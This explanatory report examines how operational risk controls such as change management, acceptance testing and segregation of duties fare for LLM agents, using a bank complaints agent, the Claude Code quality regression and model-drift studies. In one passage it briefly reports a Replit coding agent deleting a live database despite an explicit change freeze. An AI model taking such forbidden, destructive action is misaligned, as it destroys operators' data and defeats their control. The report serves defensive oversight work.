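# Operational Risk Controls for Learned Systems: Which Assumptions Fail and Which Hold

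## What do operational risk controls assume about the system they govern?

Operational risk is the risk of loss from inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems, or from external events. It includes legal risk but excludes strategic and reputational risk. This definition comes from the rules on how much capital banks must hold, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). The Basel Committee, which writes standards for bank supervisors, uses the same definition in its current guidelines, *Operational risk* (2026). For example, a bank has an operational loss when a clerk pays the wrong account or a program miscalculates interest. Banks ​classify the risk that a borrower will fail to repay as credit risk.

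Organisations limit such losses with controls, which are routine measures that prevent, detect or limit a loss. Banks, hospitals and software firms all use some version of five controls. Change management requires staff to record, assess, test and approve every change, and to be able to reverse it. Acceptance testing is the set of tests a system must pass before use. Segregation of duties means that no one party can both take and approve a consequential action. Incident classification gives an event a category and a severity, which determine who is told and how quickly. Root-cause analysis looks for the cause whose removal would prevent a recurrence.

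Where these controls cover computers, their designers had in mind programs whose behaviour somebody had written down. Many organisations now also run components whose behaviour comes from training, such as language models that answer customers or write code. Whether the old controls still work on these components depends on what the controls assume. Following one ordinary change through all five controls is the easiest way to see those assumptions.

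### One change, from ticket to investigation

Suppose a bank charges €2 on every transfer abroad and decides to waive the fee on transfers of €1,000 or more. A product manager opens a ticket, and in the EU the law determines much of what goes into it. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (2022, available on EUR-Lex) requires financial firms to record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify all changes to their systems in a controlled manner. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) adds that they must document the purpose, scope, timeline and expected outcome of each change and have a fall-back procedure ready. So the manager writes that the bank will waive the fee at €1,000 and above from 1 March, that it expects income from these fees to fall by a tenth, and that it will restore the old version if anything goes wrong. Practice outside banking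 is similar. CSF Tools' *CM-3* page reproduces a control from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, under which an organisation decides which types of change to control, reviews each proposal and keeps a record of the changes it carries out.

A programmer then changes one line of the program so that the fee is zero if the amount is at least 1,000. A second programmer compares the new line with the old one. The European Commission requires source code reviews of this kind, and wants firms to analyse outside suppliers' code too, where feasible.

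Next, an acceptance tester enters a transfer of €999.99 and gets a fee of €2, then enters €1,000 and gets no fee. Both results match the ticket. A manager who neither requested nor wrote the change approves the release. This control is called segregation of duties. The Basel Committee's reason for it is that a person or team with conflicting duties may conceal losses or errors if no second party acts alongside them.

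The new version goes live on 1 March. On 9 March an accountant notices that fees on transfers to Japan have almost vanished. The program compares the amount in the payment order with 1,000 before converting the currency, so it charges no fee on a transfer of 5,000 yen, roughly €30. The bank restores the old version that afternoon and classifies the incident. Under the Act, severity depends on factors such as how many clients the incident affected, how long it lasted, how far it spread and what it cost. Staff must also log when the anomaly occurred, when they detected it and what type it was. This incident is minor. A major one would have required a series of reports to the supervisor, the last due once the root-cause analysis was complete.

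The investigation takes an hour. The comparison is in the wrong place, so the programmer moves it to after the conversion. Under the Basel guidelines, banks should also look for weaknesses in their controls. The weakness here is that every test used euros, so the tester adds a case in yen.

### Seven assumptions

Each of these steps worked, or was easy to repair, because of some fact about the fee program that nobody at the bank had to think about. The procedures need these facts to hold in order to work, though regulators did not write them down as assumptions.

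1. Behaviour changes only when somebody makes a recorded change. The fee program did the same on 28 February as on 27 February because nobody had touched it. A log of changes is a log of behaviour only if nothing else alters behaviour.
2. A reviewer can judge a change's effect by reading it. The second programmer missed the currency problem, but it was there on the page, and a more careful reader would have caught it.
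3. A passed test would pass again. The tester entered €1,000 once. Nobody suggested entering it fifty times.
4. Test conditions represent conditions of use. The yen transfers show what happens when they don't.
5. Two checkers fail separately. If the author misses one error in ten and the reviewer independently misses one in ten, one in a hundred gets past both. If the reviewer misses exactly the errors the author misses, the figure stays at one in ten and the second check has bought nothing.
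6. A failure is a visible event with a start, an end and a category. The fee incident began with a release, ended with a rollback, and fits under processing errors. Banks typically record the dates on which an event occurred, came to light and reached the accounts, which presupposes that it has such dates.
7. A failure has a defect whose removal prevents recurrence. With the comparison in its proper place, this particular loss cannot happen again.

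### Where a learned system's behaviour comes from

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that a computer uses to calculate how likely each possible next word is in a given piece of text. At first the numbers are arbitrary and the predictions are gibberish. A training program shows the model a passage, compares its prediction with the actual next word, and shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have made that word more likely. After an enormous number of these corrections, the model writes fluent text and has learned facts and habits of argument that no programmer entered.

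A later stage of training uses rewards. The model produces many answers, people or programs score them, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring kinds of answer more frequent. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the recent skill of AI agents to methods such as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program can check the result (for instance, whether code runs). The reward determines which results score well, but not how the model reaches them.

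An organisation runs a model as part of a learned system, which also includes the model's prompts (written instructions), data sources, tools and surrounding software. The harness is the part of that software that feeds the model its inputs and turns its outputs into actions. An agent is a learned system that plans and carries out several steps with tools. Suppose the same bank installs an agent to handle complaints about fees. It reads the customer's message, looks up the account and may refund up to €50. Its prompt contains instructions to be fair and to follow bank policy, but no written rule specifies which complaints earn a refund.

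Four properties set such a system apart from the fee program.

Nondeterminism means that the same input can produce different outputs, partly because the software usually picks each word with some randomness. For example, two customers might send identical complaints and only one get a refund. *AgentAssay* (2026), a paper on testing agents, notes that an agent may choose different tools and reach different answers on the same input, so a single pass or failure in a test may be due to chance.

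Distribution shift means that the cases a system handles in use differ from those it was trained or tested on. The bank tests its agent on last year's complaints, then launches an instant-payment product, and customers write about problems that were not in any of the test cases.

Emergent behaviour is behaviour that nobody specified and that arises from training or from the interaction of parts. *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (Iyer, 2026) cites a July 2025 case in which a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite an explicit instruction to freeze all changes.

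An update is opaque if nobody can tell from the change itself how it will affect behaviour, or if the user isn't told about it. Iyer's example is GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models whose measured behaviour shifted between March and June 2023 with no transparency about the updates. A user can also make an opaque update. If the bank changes "be fair" to "be generous" in the prompt, everyone can read the edit, but no one can tell from it how many more refunds will follow.

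NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework lists ways that AI risks differ from those of traditional software. The list includes most of the issues discussed here, such as data that goes stale relative to its use, failures that are hard to predict because they come from emergent properties, and changes during training that fundamentally alter performance. The closest entry to nondeterminism is a general concern about reproducibility.

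Set against the seven assumptions, the properties do damage as follows.

| Assumption | Properties that threaten it | How it fails for the complaints agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Behaviour changes only with a recorded change | Opaque update, distribution shift | The supplier alters the model under the same name, or the complaints change and the error rate climbs while the system stays as it was |
| 2. A reviewer can judge a change by reading it | Opaque update, emergent behaviour | New parameters are unreadable, and one new word in a prompt can alter cases the reviewer never pictured |
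| 3. A passed test would pass again | Nondeterminism, opaque update | The same complaint draws another answer on the next run or after the next update |
| 4. Test conditions represent conditions of use | Distribution shift, emergent behaviour | Customers raise new problems, and some behaviour appears only with live tools and long tasks |
| 5. Two checkers fail separately | Emergent behaviour, opaque update | An agent and a checker built on one model share its learned flaws, and one update alters both |
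| 6. A failure is a visible event with a start, an end and a category | Nondeterminism, distribution shift, emergent behaviour | Wrong refunds come and go, or build up slowly, or fit no existing category |
| 7. A failure has a removable defect | Emergent behaviour, nondeterminism | The behaviour sits in no single line, and investigators may fail to reproduce it |

These entries follow from the definitions and do not show how often each failure occurs in practice. Every row names at least two properties, so a supplier that made its models perfectly repeatable would still not fully restore any of the assumptions.

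The fifth and seventh rows have some support in the literature on agents. On the fifth, Reid and colleagues point out that when an organisation starts many instances of an agent from one specification, a single flaw repeats across all of them. They see no parallel for this in a workforce of people who think independently. On the seventh, *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026), a paper on software engineering with agents, notes that an agent can do the wrong thing even when its code is correct, because it misreads what the user wants, picks the wrong tool or loses track of the context. An investigator would then find no defect in the code.

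### An attempt to work out the size of the gap

Iyer, an independent researcher writing about software management, identifies three assumptions in managers' usual ways of handling risk: software behaves deterministically, changes arrive as discrete events an auditor can trace, and every component has a clear owner. Iyer thinks teams that build and run agents violate all three. The first corresponds to assumption 3 above, and the second to assumptions 1 and 2. The third does not match any of the seven, since it concerns the organisation more than the system. It still bears on assumptions 6 and 7, because somebody has to receive the incident and have the authority to end it.

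Iyer then calculates how much protection teams lose, using three hypothetical types of team. These are ordinary software teams, hybrid teams and "AI-native" teams, whose main outputs come from models and whose agents act without approval at each step. The types differ in what they monitor, who owns what and who may stop what. Iyer scores each type against a list of failure scenarios, giving 0 to 2 points each for detection, containment and escalation. A total of 2 or less out of 6 counts as low coverage. The median total falls from 4.5 for ordinary teams to 4 for hybrid teams and 3 for AI-native teams. Coverage is low in 5 of the 15 scenarios that apply to AI-native teams and in none of those that apply to the other two types.

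In the worst case, one team updates its model so that the average output stays the same but the spread widens. A second team's program expects exact values and still receives data in the right format. This case scores 0 because no alarm fires on either side, 1 because someone can restore the old model after tracing the fault by hand, and 0 because neither team owns the problem. If the receiving program checks for spread, the total rises from 1 to 3. Iyer concludes that the least-covered failures lie more at the connections between systems than inside the AI-native team.

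Iyer derived these findings and did not observe them in any real team, as the paper stresses. They depend on the premise that AI-native teams have no named owner for the declared behaviour of their tools, the chain of actions an agent takes, or the boundary with other teams. If the modelled team has those owners, all five low scores disappear. The findings also depend on a reasonable scoping rule, which excludes scenarios that a given type of team cannot experience. If every scenario is applied to every team, ordinary software teams have the most low scores. As a check against practice, three senior engineering managers rated the framework, and they recognised the item in 90 of their 94 ratings. This makes the scenarios plausible but does not show how often they happen, so the paper is more useful as a precise hypothesis than as a measurement.

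In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of how agent developers handle the risks of their own products, 13 of 35 participants said that the technology was too new for mature controls to exist. Participants also used language models to check the output of other language models, but the checkers introduced some of the same nondeterminism they were meant to reduce.

### Ordinary software breaks the assumptions too

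None of the seven assumptions holds perfectly even for programs like the fee program. The fee rule broke the fourth. A timing bug, where the result depends on which of two operations finishes first, breaks the third, because the program can pass a test a thousand times and fail on the next run. Suppliers of operating systems and online services update their products overnight, and a customer may learn of the change from its effects. The European Commission's rules already allow for some of this by letting firms assess and approve an emergency change after making it.

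One of the costliest failures in Iyer's own collection of incidents involved no learned model. Robodebt, an automated Australian scheme to recover welfare overpayments, used simple arithmetic to estimate a person's fortnightly income from an average. It raised about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts because it treated that estimate as what the person had actually earned each fortnight.

Operational risk has always included staff, who are no more predictable than software. Reviewers cannot read an employee's reasoning, and the same clerk may decide the same case differently on different days. Organisations manage this by limiting permissions, separating duties and keeping audit trails, and Reid and colleagues expect those practices to extend to agents. They also say the comparison has limits, because a failure among agents can spread faster than a supervisor can step in, and the threat of dismissal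 or liability does not deter agents.

Learned systems, then, differ from other systems in how often and how badly the assumptions fail. A programmer who finds a timing bug can usually remove it, and the program is then as repeatable as any other. A learned system is exactly repeatable only when its parameters are frozen and random choice is switched off, and Iyer notes that production systems do not run under those conditions. Other repairs have drawbacks too. Developers in *The Perils of Agency* found that reducing an agent's risk often meant cutting back the autonomy and adaptability that made it an agent.

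## Does change management still catch the changes that alter behaviour?

Change management rests on two of the seven assumptions: behaviour changes only when somebody makes a recorded change, and a reviewer can judge a change by reading it. The control works fairly well for ordinary software. *Learning from Change* (Kapel, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 175,000 change tickets that the Dutch bank ING closed in the year to October 2023. Tickets there go through much the same steps as the fee change, and the product's owner has to accept the risk before a change goes live. About 4,000 of the changes (2.4%) caused an incident in the top two of the bank's five priority levels. The true share may be higher, because a change counted only if someone had named it in the incident ticket, and engineers handling an incident tend to give paperwork lower priority.

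A figure counted this way leaves out any change to a learned system that never had a ticket, however much damage the change does.

### Eight places where behaviour can change

The table below lists the parts of the bank's complaints agent. Reasoning effort is a setting for how long a model works on a problem before it answers, and context handling determines which earlier text the model sees at each step. The last column is a judgement about common practice, not a survey result.

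| Where behaviour can change | Example | Is there usually a ticket? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (the model's parameters) | The bank retrains its own model on this year's complaints | Yes |
| Prompt | "Be fair" becomes "be generous" | Only if the bank treats prompts as code |
| Reasoning effort | Someone lowers the setting to save money | Sometimes, since it may be one value in a settings page |
| Context handling | The harness drops older messages from long conversations | Yes, because it is program code |
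| Retrieved documents | The policy team rewrites the page on refunds | No, because the team sees it as editing a document |
| Tools | The payments team changes what an account lookup returns | Yes, but with the payments team |
| Serving software | The supplier moves the model to other chips or stores its parameters less precisely | Not at the bank |
| Supplier updates | The supplier puts a new model behind the old name | Not at the bank, unless the supplier announces it |

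The bank could close part of this gap with a stricter rule on what needs a ticket, but it cannot impose that rule on its supplier. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) describes the same problem in banks' model inventories: a bank may fully validate an agent and find it running on different weights the next day, with no change event on the bank's side.

Approved prompts can change without approval too. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which users of the platform X received a version of the chatbot Grok with a modified system prompt, the standing instructions a model gets before any user's message. Grok's maker blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

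### Three changes to Claude Code

The best-documented case of recorded changes going wrong involves Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which reads and edits a programmer's files. In March and April 2026, many users complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traced the complaints to three changes. All three were in the product around the underlying Claude model, whose weights stayed the same.

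On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long periods of thinking made the program look frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. A dialog box explained the change to users, who soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the default, and on 7 April, after 34 days, it restored the high default.

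The second change was meant to save computation. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that Claude has a record of why it made each edit. From 26 March, the software was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session that had been idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, it also cleared the reasoning on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and make odd choices of tool. The bug got past several human and automated code reviews, unit tests (which check one piece of code), end-to-end tests (which run the whole product), automated verification and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments also hid it from people trying to reproduce it. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on 10 April, after 15 days.

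On 16 April, Anthropic released a new model, Opus 4.7, and added a line to the system prompt instructing the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt and used a broader set of evaluations to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

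The 3% drop could be due to chance. Anthropic doesn't say how many evaluations were in the broader set or how many cases were in the evaluation that fell, and if you run enough evaluations, one of them will fall by chance. A drop on two models makes this less likely. Anthropic also attributes the harm to the line in combination with other prompt changes, so the same line might have no effect in another prompt.

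Only the caching failure was an ordinary bug. The code ran a step on every turn when its author meant it to run only once, and a careful reader with the right files could see the mistake. When Anthropic later gave its automated reviewer the faulty code and all the relevant repositories, the Opus 4.7 version found the bug and the Opus 4.6 version missed it. So the assumption that a reviewer can judge a change by reading it held here, and the remedy is better review, because the original reviewers missed a bug they could have found.

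A change ticket for either the word limit or the effort setting would have been complete and correct. The word limit was clear and did what it said, and a reviewer could not have told from reading it that it would make the code worse. With the effort setting, everyone involved knew that less thinking means somewhat worse answers, and Anthropic had measured this, but the company misjudged how much users would mind.

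Approving each change separately also failed to account for their overlap. Lower effort and the caching bug were both live from 26 March to 7 April, and each affected different users at different times. According to Anthropic, the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation and was at first hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback.

Customers had even less information. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that company representatives first pointed to the public changelog, where they said two changes had been announced. Customers can learn from a changelog that something changed, but they need to know how the change affects their own work. One user quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* pointed out that a person at the keyboard notices worse answers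 and corrects them, while in an automated pipeline the errors go unnoticed until several tasks later.

### A better average can hide new failures

Suppose the bank tests an old and a new version of its complaints agent on the same 1,000 past complaints. The old version decides 900 correctly and the new one 920. The approver sees a gain of two percentage points and signs. The case-by-case results could look like this:

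| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The new version has fixed 60 cases and broken 40. Its regression rate, the share of previously correct cases it now gets wrong, is 40 out of 900, or 4.4%. Half of its 80 errors are new. The totals correct would still be 900 and 920 if it had broken no cases and fixed 20, or broken 80 and fixed all 100.

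The bank can't judge a new version only by how many cases it gets right overall, because some errors do more harm than others and staff have adapted to the old version. They learn which cases the old version gets wrong, check those, and stop checking the rest, so new errors fall in cases that nobody checks. The new errors may also cluster, for example among customers who write in one language.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted how often real updates to small models with public weights turned correct answers into wrong ones. From Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, rose by 2.1 percentage points. But the new model got 365 of the 1,245 questions that the old one had answered correctly wrong, a regression rate of 29.3%. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, the rate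 for the same update was only 2.6%, or 31 of 1,196.

I would not carry these rates over to a commercial model of late 2026.

 

The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters and ran without an explicit reasoning phase. The old Qwen model answered 41% of the 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions correctly, and a model that often guesses will, after any update, get some questions wrong that it had guessed correctly before. The arithmetic in the table still applies to a model of any size.

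*MUSCLE* (2024), an earlier study, found regression rates above 60% in some updates and more regressions where the average gain was small, which suggests that small gains deserve more suspicion than large ones. Sheng and Lu's results fit that pattern on MMLU-Pro, where the regression rate falls from 29.3% for a gain of 2.1 points to 24.7% for a gain of 14.2. On GSM8K, however, the update with the largest gain broke more answers than the one with the smallest.

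Neither of the two available technical repairs is ready for a bank to rely on. *MUSCLE* describes an adapter, a small set of extra parameters trained to keep the new model's correct answers in line with the old one's. It reduced regressions, but only someone with access to the model's weights can train it. Sheng and Lu tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. Only one of the three cases they report in detail showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points on a set of 164 programming problems, or about three problems. They also chose the signal for flagging risky requests after seeing the results, and no single signal worked across all tasks and updates.

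Nobody can yet predict which cases a change will break, so the bank has to run the old and new versions on the same cases. Along with the average result, it has to give the approver a list of the cases that only the new version gets wrong and what each error would cost.

### When the supplier makes the change

ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, advises organisations to release retrained models only after approval, test updated models on known cases, and log which version produced which output. This is sensible advice for organisations that update their own models, but many rent models that the provider updates.

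The best-known early evidence on rented models is the 2023 shift in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that Iyer cites, which was measured in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023). GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether a number was prime fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. In a post that summer, quoted in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, OpenAI conceded that although most metrics had improved, "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse".

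AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* disputed many readers' conclusion that the study proved GPT-4 had become less capable. A model's capabilities come mostly from its first, very expensive stage of training, while later, cheaper fine-tuning changes how it behaves, so behaviour can change a lot while capability stays the same. The critics also noticed that every number in the original test was prime. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June one nearly always guessed "composite". They concluded that both were equally bad at the task.

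The study's current version has 500 primes and 500 composites, and its results support only part of this criticism. The June GPT-4 did call almost every number composite, which gives about 50% accuracy on a balanced test. But the March version scored 84%, too high for a model that always gives the same answer. The choice of composites probably explains the disagreement. The critics left out numbers with a factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues drew from all composites, including easily spotted even numbers.

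The dispute matters little to a customer whose program relied on the March answers, because it gets wrong ones in June whether the model has lost the ability or just requires a different prompt. The critics made this point themselves, and also noted that the June GPT-4 put extra text around its code, which was perhaps meant to be helpful but breaks any program that runs the output directly.

Chen and colleagues compared two dated versions that customers could choose between, so they did not catch a silent change. A more recent test comes closer. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under a single name that the supplier can reassign to newer versions, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The review also notes that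 none of these studies states the smallest change it could reliably measure. It cites a control from the 2023 study, in which the same version, asked again, gave a different answer in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases. A bank should run that check before it compares versions. If the old agent gives a different answer on 3% of complaints when asked again, much of a 4.4% regression rate may be noise.

### What version pinning fixes

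Version pinning means asking the supplier for one dated version instead of the newest. It is worth doing because it turns a supplier's release into a change that the bank schedules. The bank can then open a ticket, test the new version against the old, and revert if the new one performs poorly.

Pinning a model version has three gaps. First, suppliers retire old versions, so customers can only postpone an update. In 2023, OpenAI kept its dated versions for only a few months. Second, everything around a pinned model can still change. In April 2026, people who used Anthropic's models through Claude Code had weeks of trouble, while Anthropic's direct service for developers, which offered the same models, was unaffected. Third, customers have no practical way to check that a pinned version stays the same from one day to the next.

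Chauvin and colleagues built a cheap test for that last problem. Some suppliers return, along with the text, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely next tokens (words or pieces of words). Every hour the researchers sent each service the single letter "x", asked for one token and recorded these numbers. The numbers fluctuate even when nothing has changed, partly because the supplier's computers process several customers' requests together. So the method compares the averages of 24 readings with those of the next 24, and raises an alarm only if the difference is far outside that service's normal range.

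The study covered 189 endpoints, each of them one model offered by one supplier, and some were monitored for four months or more. It found 37 suspected changes at 7 of the 10 suppliers, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. None were at OpenAI, which supplied 19 of the endpoints. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected models with public weights, which customers might expect to be the most stable.

No supplier confirmed any of these changes. Lambda and Nebius replied that they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The method cannot distinguish new weights from new hardware, and one alarm seems to reflect a superficial change in how the supplier turned tokens into text. The 37 are therefore changes in output, and it is unknown how many made answers worse.

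The strongest argument for such a detector is its low cost. At GPT-4.1 rates, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, against $146 and $332 for the two methods the researchers compared it with. But only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many suppliers, returned the probabilities it needs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that needs only the output text. It searches for prompts for which two outputs are almost equally likely, because even a tiny change in the model can then shift how often each one appears. In laboratory tests it was about as accurate as methods that use probabilities, at a thirtieth of the cost of the next best text-only method. *You've Changed* (2025) proposes that developers pool their samples in shared observatories, so that each customer doesn't have to collect its own.

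A detector's alarm is only a reason for the bank to investigate, so it should open a change ticket and start the comparison of old and new answers, just as an announced update would.

### Redesigned controls and their evidence

Treating prompts as code is the simplest fix. Narayanan and Nagaraj propose a prompt registry that stores each version of an agent's system prompt with its hash, a short string computed from the text that changes if even one character does. Whenever the agent runs, the software computes the hash of the prompt in use and compares it with the registered one. If the two differ, the software alerts staff and suspends the agent until someone reviews the change.

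A registry of this kind should catch the sort of edit that Grok's maker blamed on rogue employees, as long as they cannot also edit the registry. It would have let Anthropic's word limit through, because Anthropic had approved it. The evidence is also thin, because the paper's simulation uses artificial data in place of a language model and does not test the registry.

Narayanan and Nagaraj would also suspend an agent whenever its supplier releases a new version of the underlying model, and reinstate it only after it passes its tests again. They would allow no exceptions for the two riskier of their three tiers. This strict rule suits an agent that approves loans better than one that answers questions about opening hours, and it works only for updates that the supplier's system reports.

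Testing has to replace reading as the way to check approved changes. Anthropic has committed to running a broad set of evaluations, separately for each model, on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep removing lines one at a time to see what each does. The April case is direct evidence for both practices, since removing lines and testing on a broader set of evaluations revealed an effect that weeks of narrower testing had missed. Removing single lines takes a moderate number of runs. A 40-line prompt needs 41, one with the full prompt and one for each line removed. But if two lines do harm only together, removing them one at a time may mislead, and testing every pair takes another 780 runs.

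Anthropic is also adding soak periods, in which a change runs for a while before wider release, and gradual rollouts for any change that might reduce the model's intelligence. In a gradual rollout, some users get the new version while the rest stay on the old one, so staff can compare the two groups over the same days. That would have helped in March, when complaints were hard to separate from ordinary variation. Staff would also have needed to measure the right sessions, because the caching bug affected those that had been idle for an hour, and an average over all sessions could have hidden it. Anthropic has not published results for these controls, so the case for them so far rests on the failure that prompted them.

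Customers that keep their agents' logs can look for some changes in behaviour without the supplier's help. InfoQ describes an audit in which Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the agent had moved from reading code first towards editing it first. Some of the audit's claims go beyond what Anthropic confirmed, but the reported symptoms closely match the three causes.

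### Approving changes in advance

Medical device regulation has a more developed model. In the US, the maker of an approved high-risk device generally has to file a supplement with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before changing the device. As the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains, the maker can skip the supplement for changes that follow a predetermined change control plan, provided the device remains safe and effective. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device.

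FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) asks for a description of the planned modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. Healthcare Dive adds that each modification should be specific enough to verify and must stay within the device's intended use. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) gives examples such as accepting images from new equipment or retraining the model.

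*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how the makers of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, checked a retrained version. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease whom it identifies) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom it clears). No patient could appear in both the training and the test data. The makers also compared the two versions in subgroups of patients to confirm that the new one did no worse.

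This suits learned systems well because the regulator approves a test and a pass mark, rather than having to judge new parameters by reading them. The subgroup comparison would also catch new errors that cluster in one group. It could still miss 40 broken cases scattered evenly across groups, so a plan should also count regressions case by case.

Few manufacturers have used these plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counts them in 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found similarly low use from 2023 to 2025, which they call a "missed opportunity". Low use also leaves few completed updates from which to learn whether the plans prevent harm.

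A plan has to describe changes before they happen, which is hard for a product built on another company's language model. A manufacturer can commit to retesting after each supplier update, but it cannot describe an update that the supplier has not yet designed. The FDA has begun to consider generative AI in medical devices. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) reports that an FDA discussion paper from this year suggests benchmarking modified devices again, but does not say what evidence is needed for a change that a language model has judged to be an improvement. *When evaluation becomes intervention* proposes that manufacturers document an independent clinical evaluation of every such change.

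## How much testing does a system with variable outputs need?

The tester of the fee program entered €1,000 once, saw no fee and moved on. A single run isn't enough for the complaints agent, because its answers vary from run to run. The bank needs to know how many tests to run and what it can conclude from a given number of passes.

### Why the same question gets different answers

Most of the variation is deliberate, because the software picks each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours the most likely tokens. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely token, so the randomness should disappear.

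On most services, a language model can give different outputs for the same input even when it always picks the most likely token, because of rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,230. If the two fours are added first, 1,230 + 8 rounds to 1,240. The differences inside a language model are usually far smaller than this. But when two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that token.

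In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that the order of addition varies mainly because the batch of requests varies. A server processes several customers' requests together, and its graphics chip may split up the sums differently for three requests than for thirty. Many engineers had thought the cause was the chip's cores, which work in parallel and finish in no fixed order, but multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on such a chip gives the same result every time, to the last bit. The calculation would come out the same if the whole batch were identical, but no customer controls who else is using the service.

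Qwen3-235B, a large model with public weights, gave 80 different answers when prompted 1,000 times at temperature 0 with "Tell me about Richard Feynman". The most common answer appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are true, and the test used a single prompt, so it doesn't show how often batching would change a decision, such as whether to approve a refund.

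The fix is to rewrite the small programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, so that they add in the same order whatever the size of the batch. With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the system ran more slowly. On a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with a first version of the fix and 42 with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the approach was built into SGLang, a widely used program for serving models.

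Operators have been slow to offer customers repeatable output. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for it can force every other request in the batch through slower kernels, which cut throughput by 56% in its test. *CoRun* (2026) avoids some of this slowdown by padding batches to a constant shape, so it can keep using most of the fast kernels. The guarantee still holds only while the model, the serving software and the type of chip stay the same (*DiFR*, 2025), and a bank that rents its model controls none of these.

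### Sensitivity to wording

Even if the supplier offered perfectly repeatable output, the repeatability would cover only identical inputs, and customers don't write identical complaints. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan". An agent that always handles the first correctly and always fails on the second is perfectly repeatable, but testing only the first phrase, even a thousand times, would not reveal the failure.

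The effect of wording seems to depend on the task. In *AlienBench* (2026), which measures how novel a model's inventions are, Mistral Large 4 was the most sensitive model tested. It scored 5.16 on the original prompt and between 5.27 and 7.97 on five rewordings, with ten responses per rewording. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites work by Salinas and colleagues in which adding spaces or polite phrases changed some answers on classification tasks. However, *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reworded 262 questions and found no statistically reliable shift in the behaviour it measured in any of four models. Even when the average doesn't change, individual answers can flip in both directions, so a customer could still be refused because of how they worded a request.

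There is also no safe way to write a prompt. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) sorted the wording of prompts for models that judge other models' work along six dimensions, such as how the prompt describes the judge's role. No dimension consistently made the judges agree more. This affects both the system the bank is testing and the tests themselves, since the bank may well use such a judge to mark them.

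### From a pass mark to a failure rate

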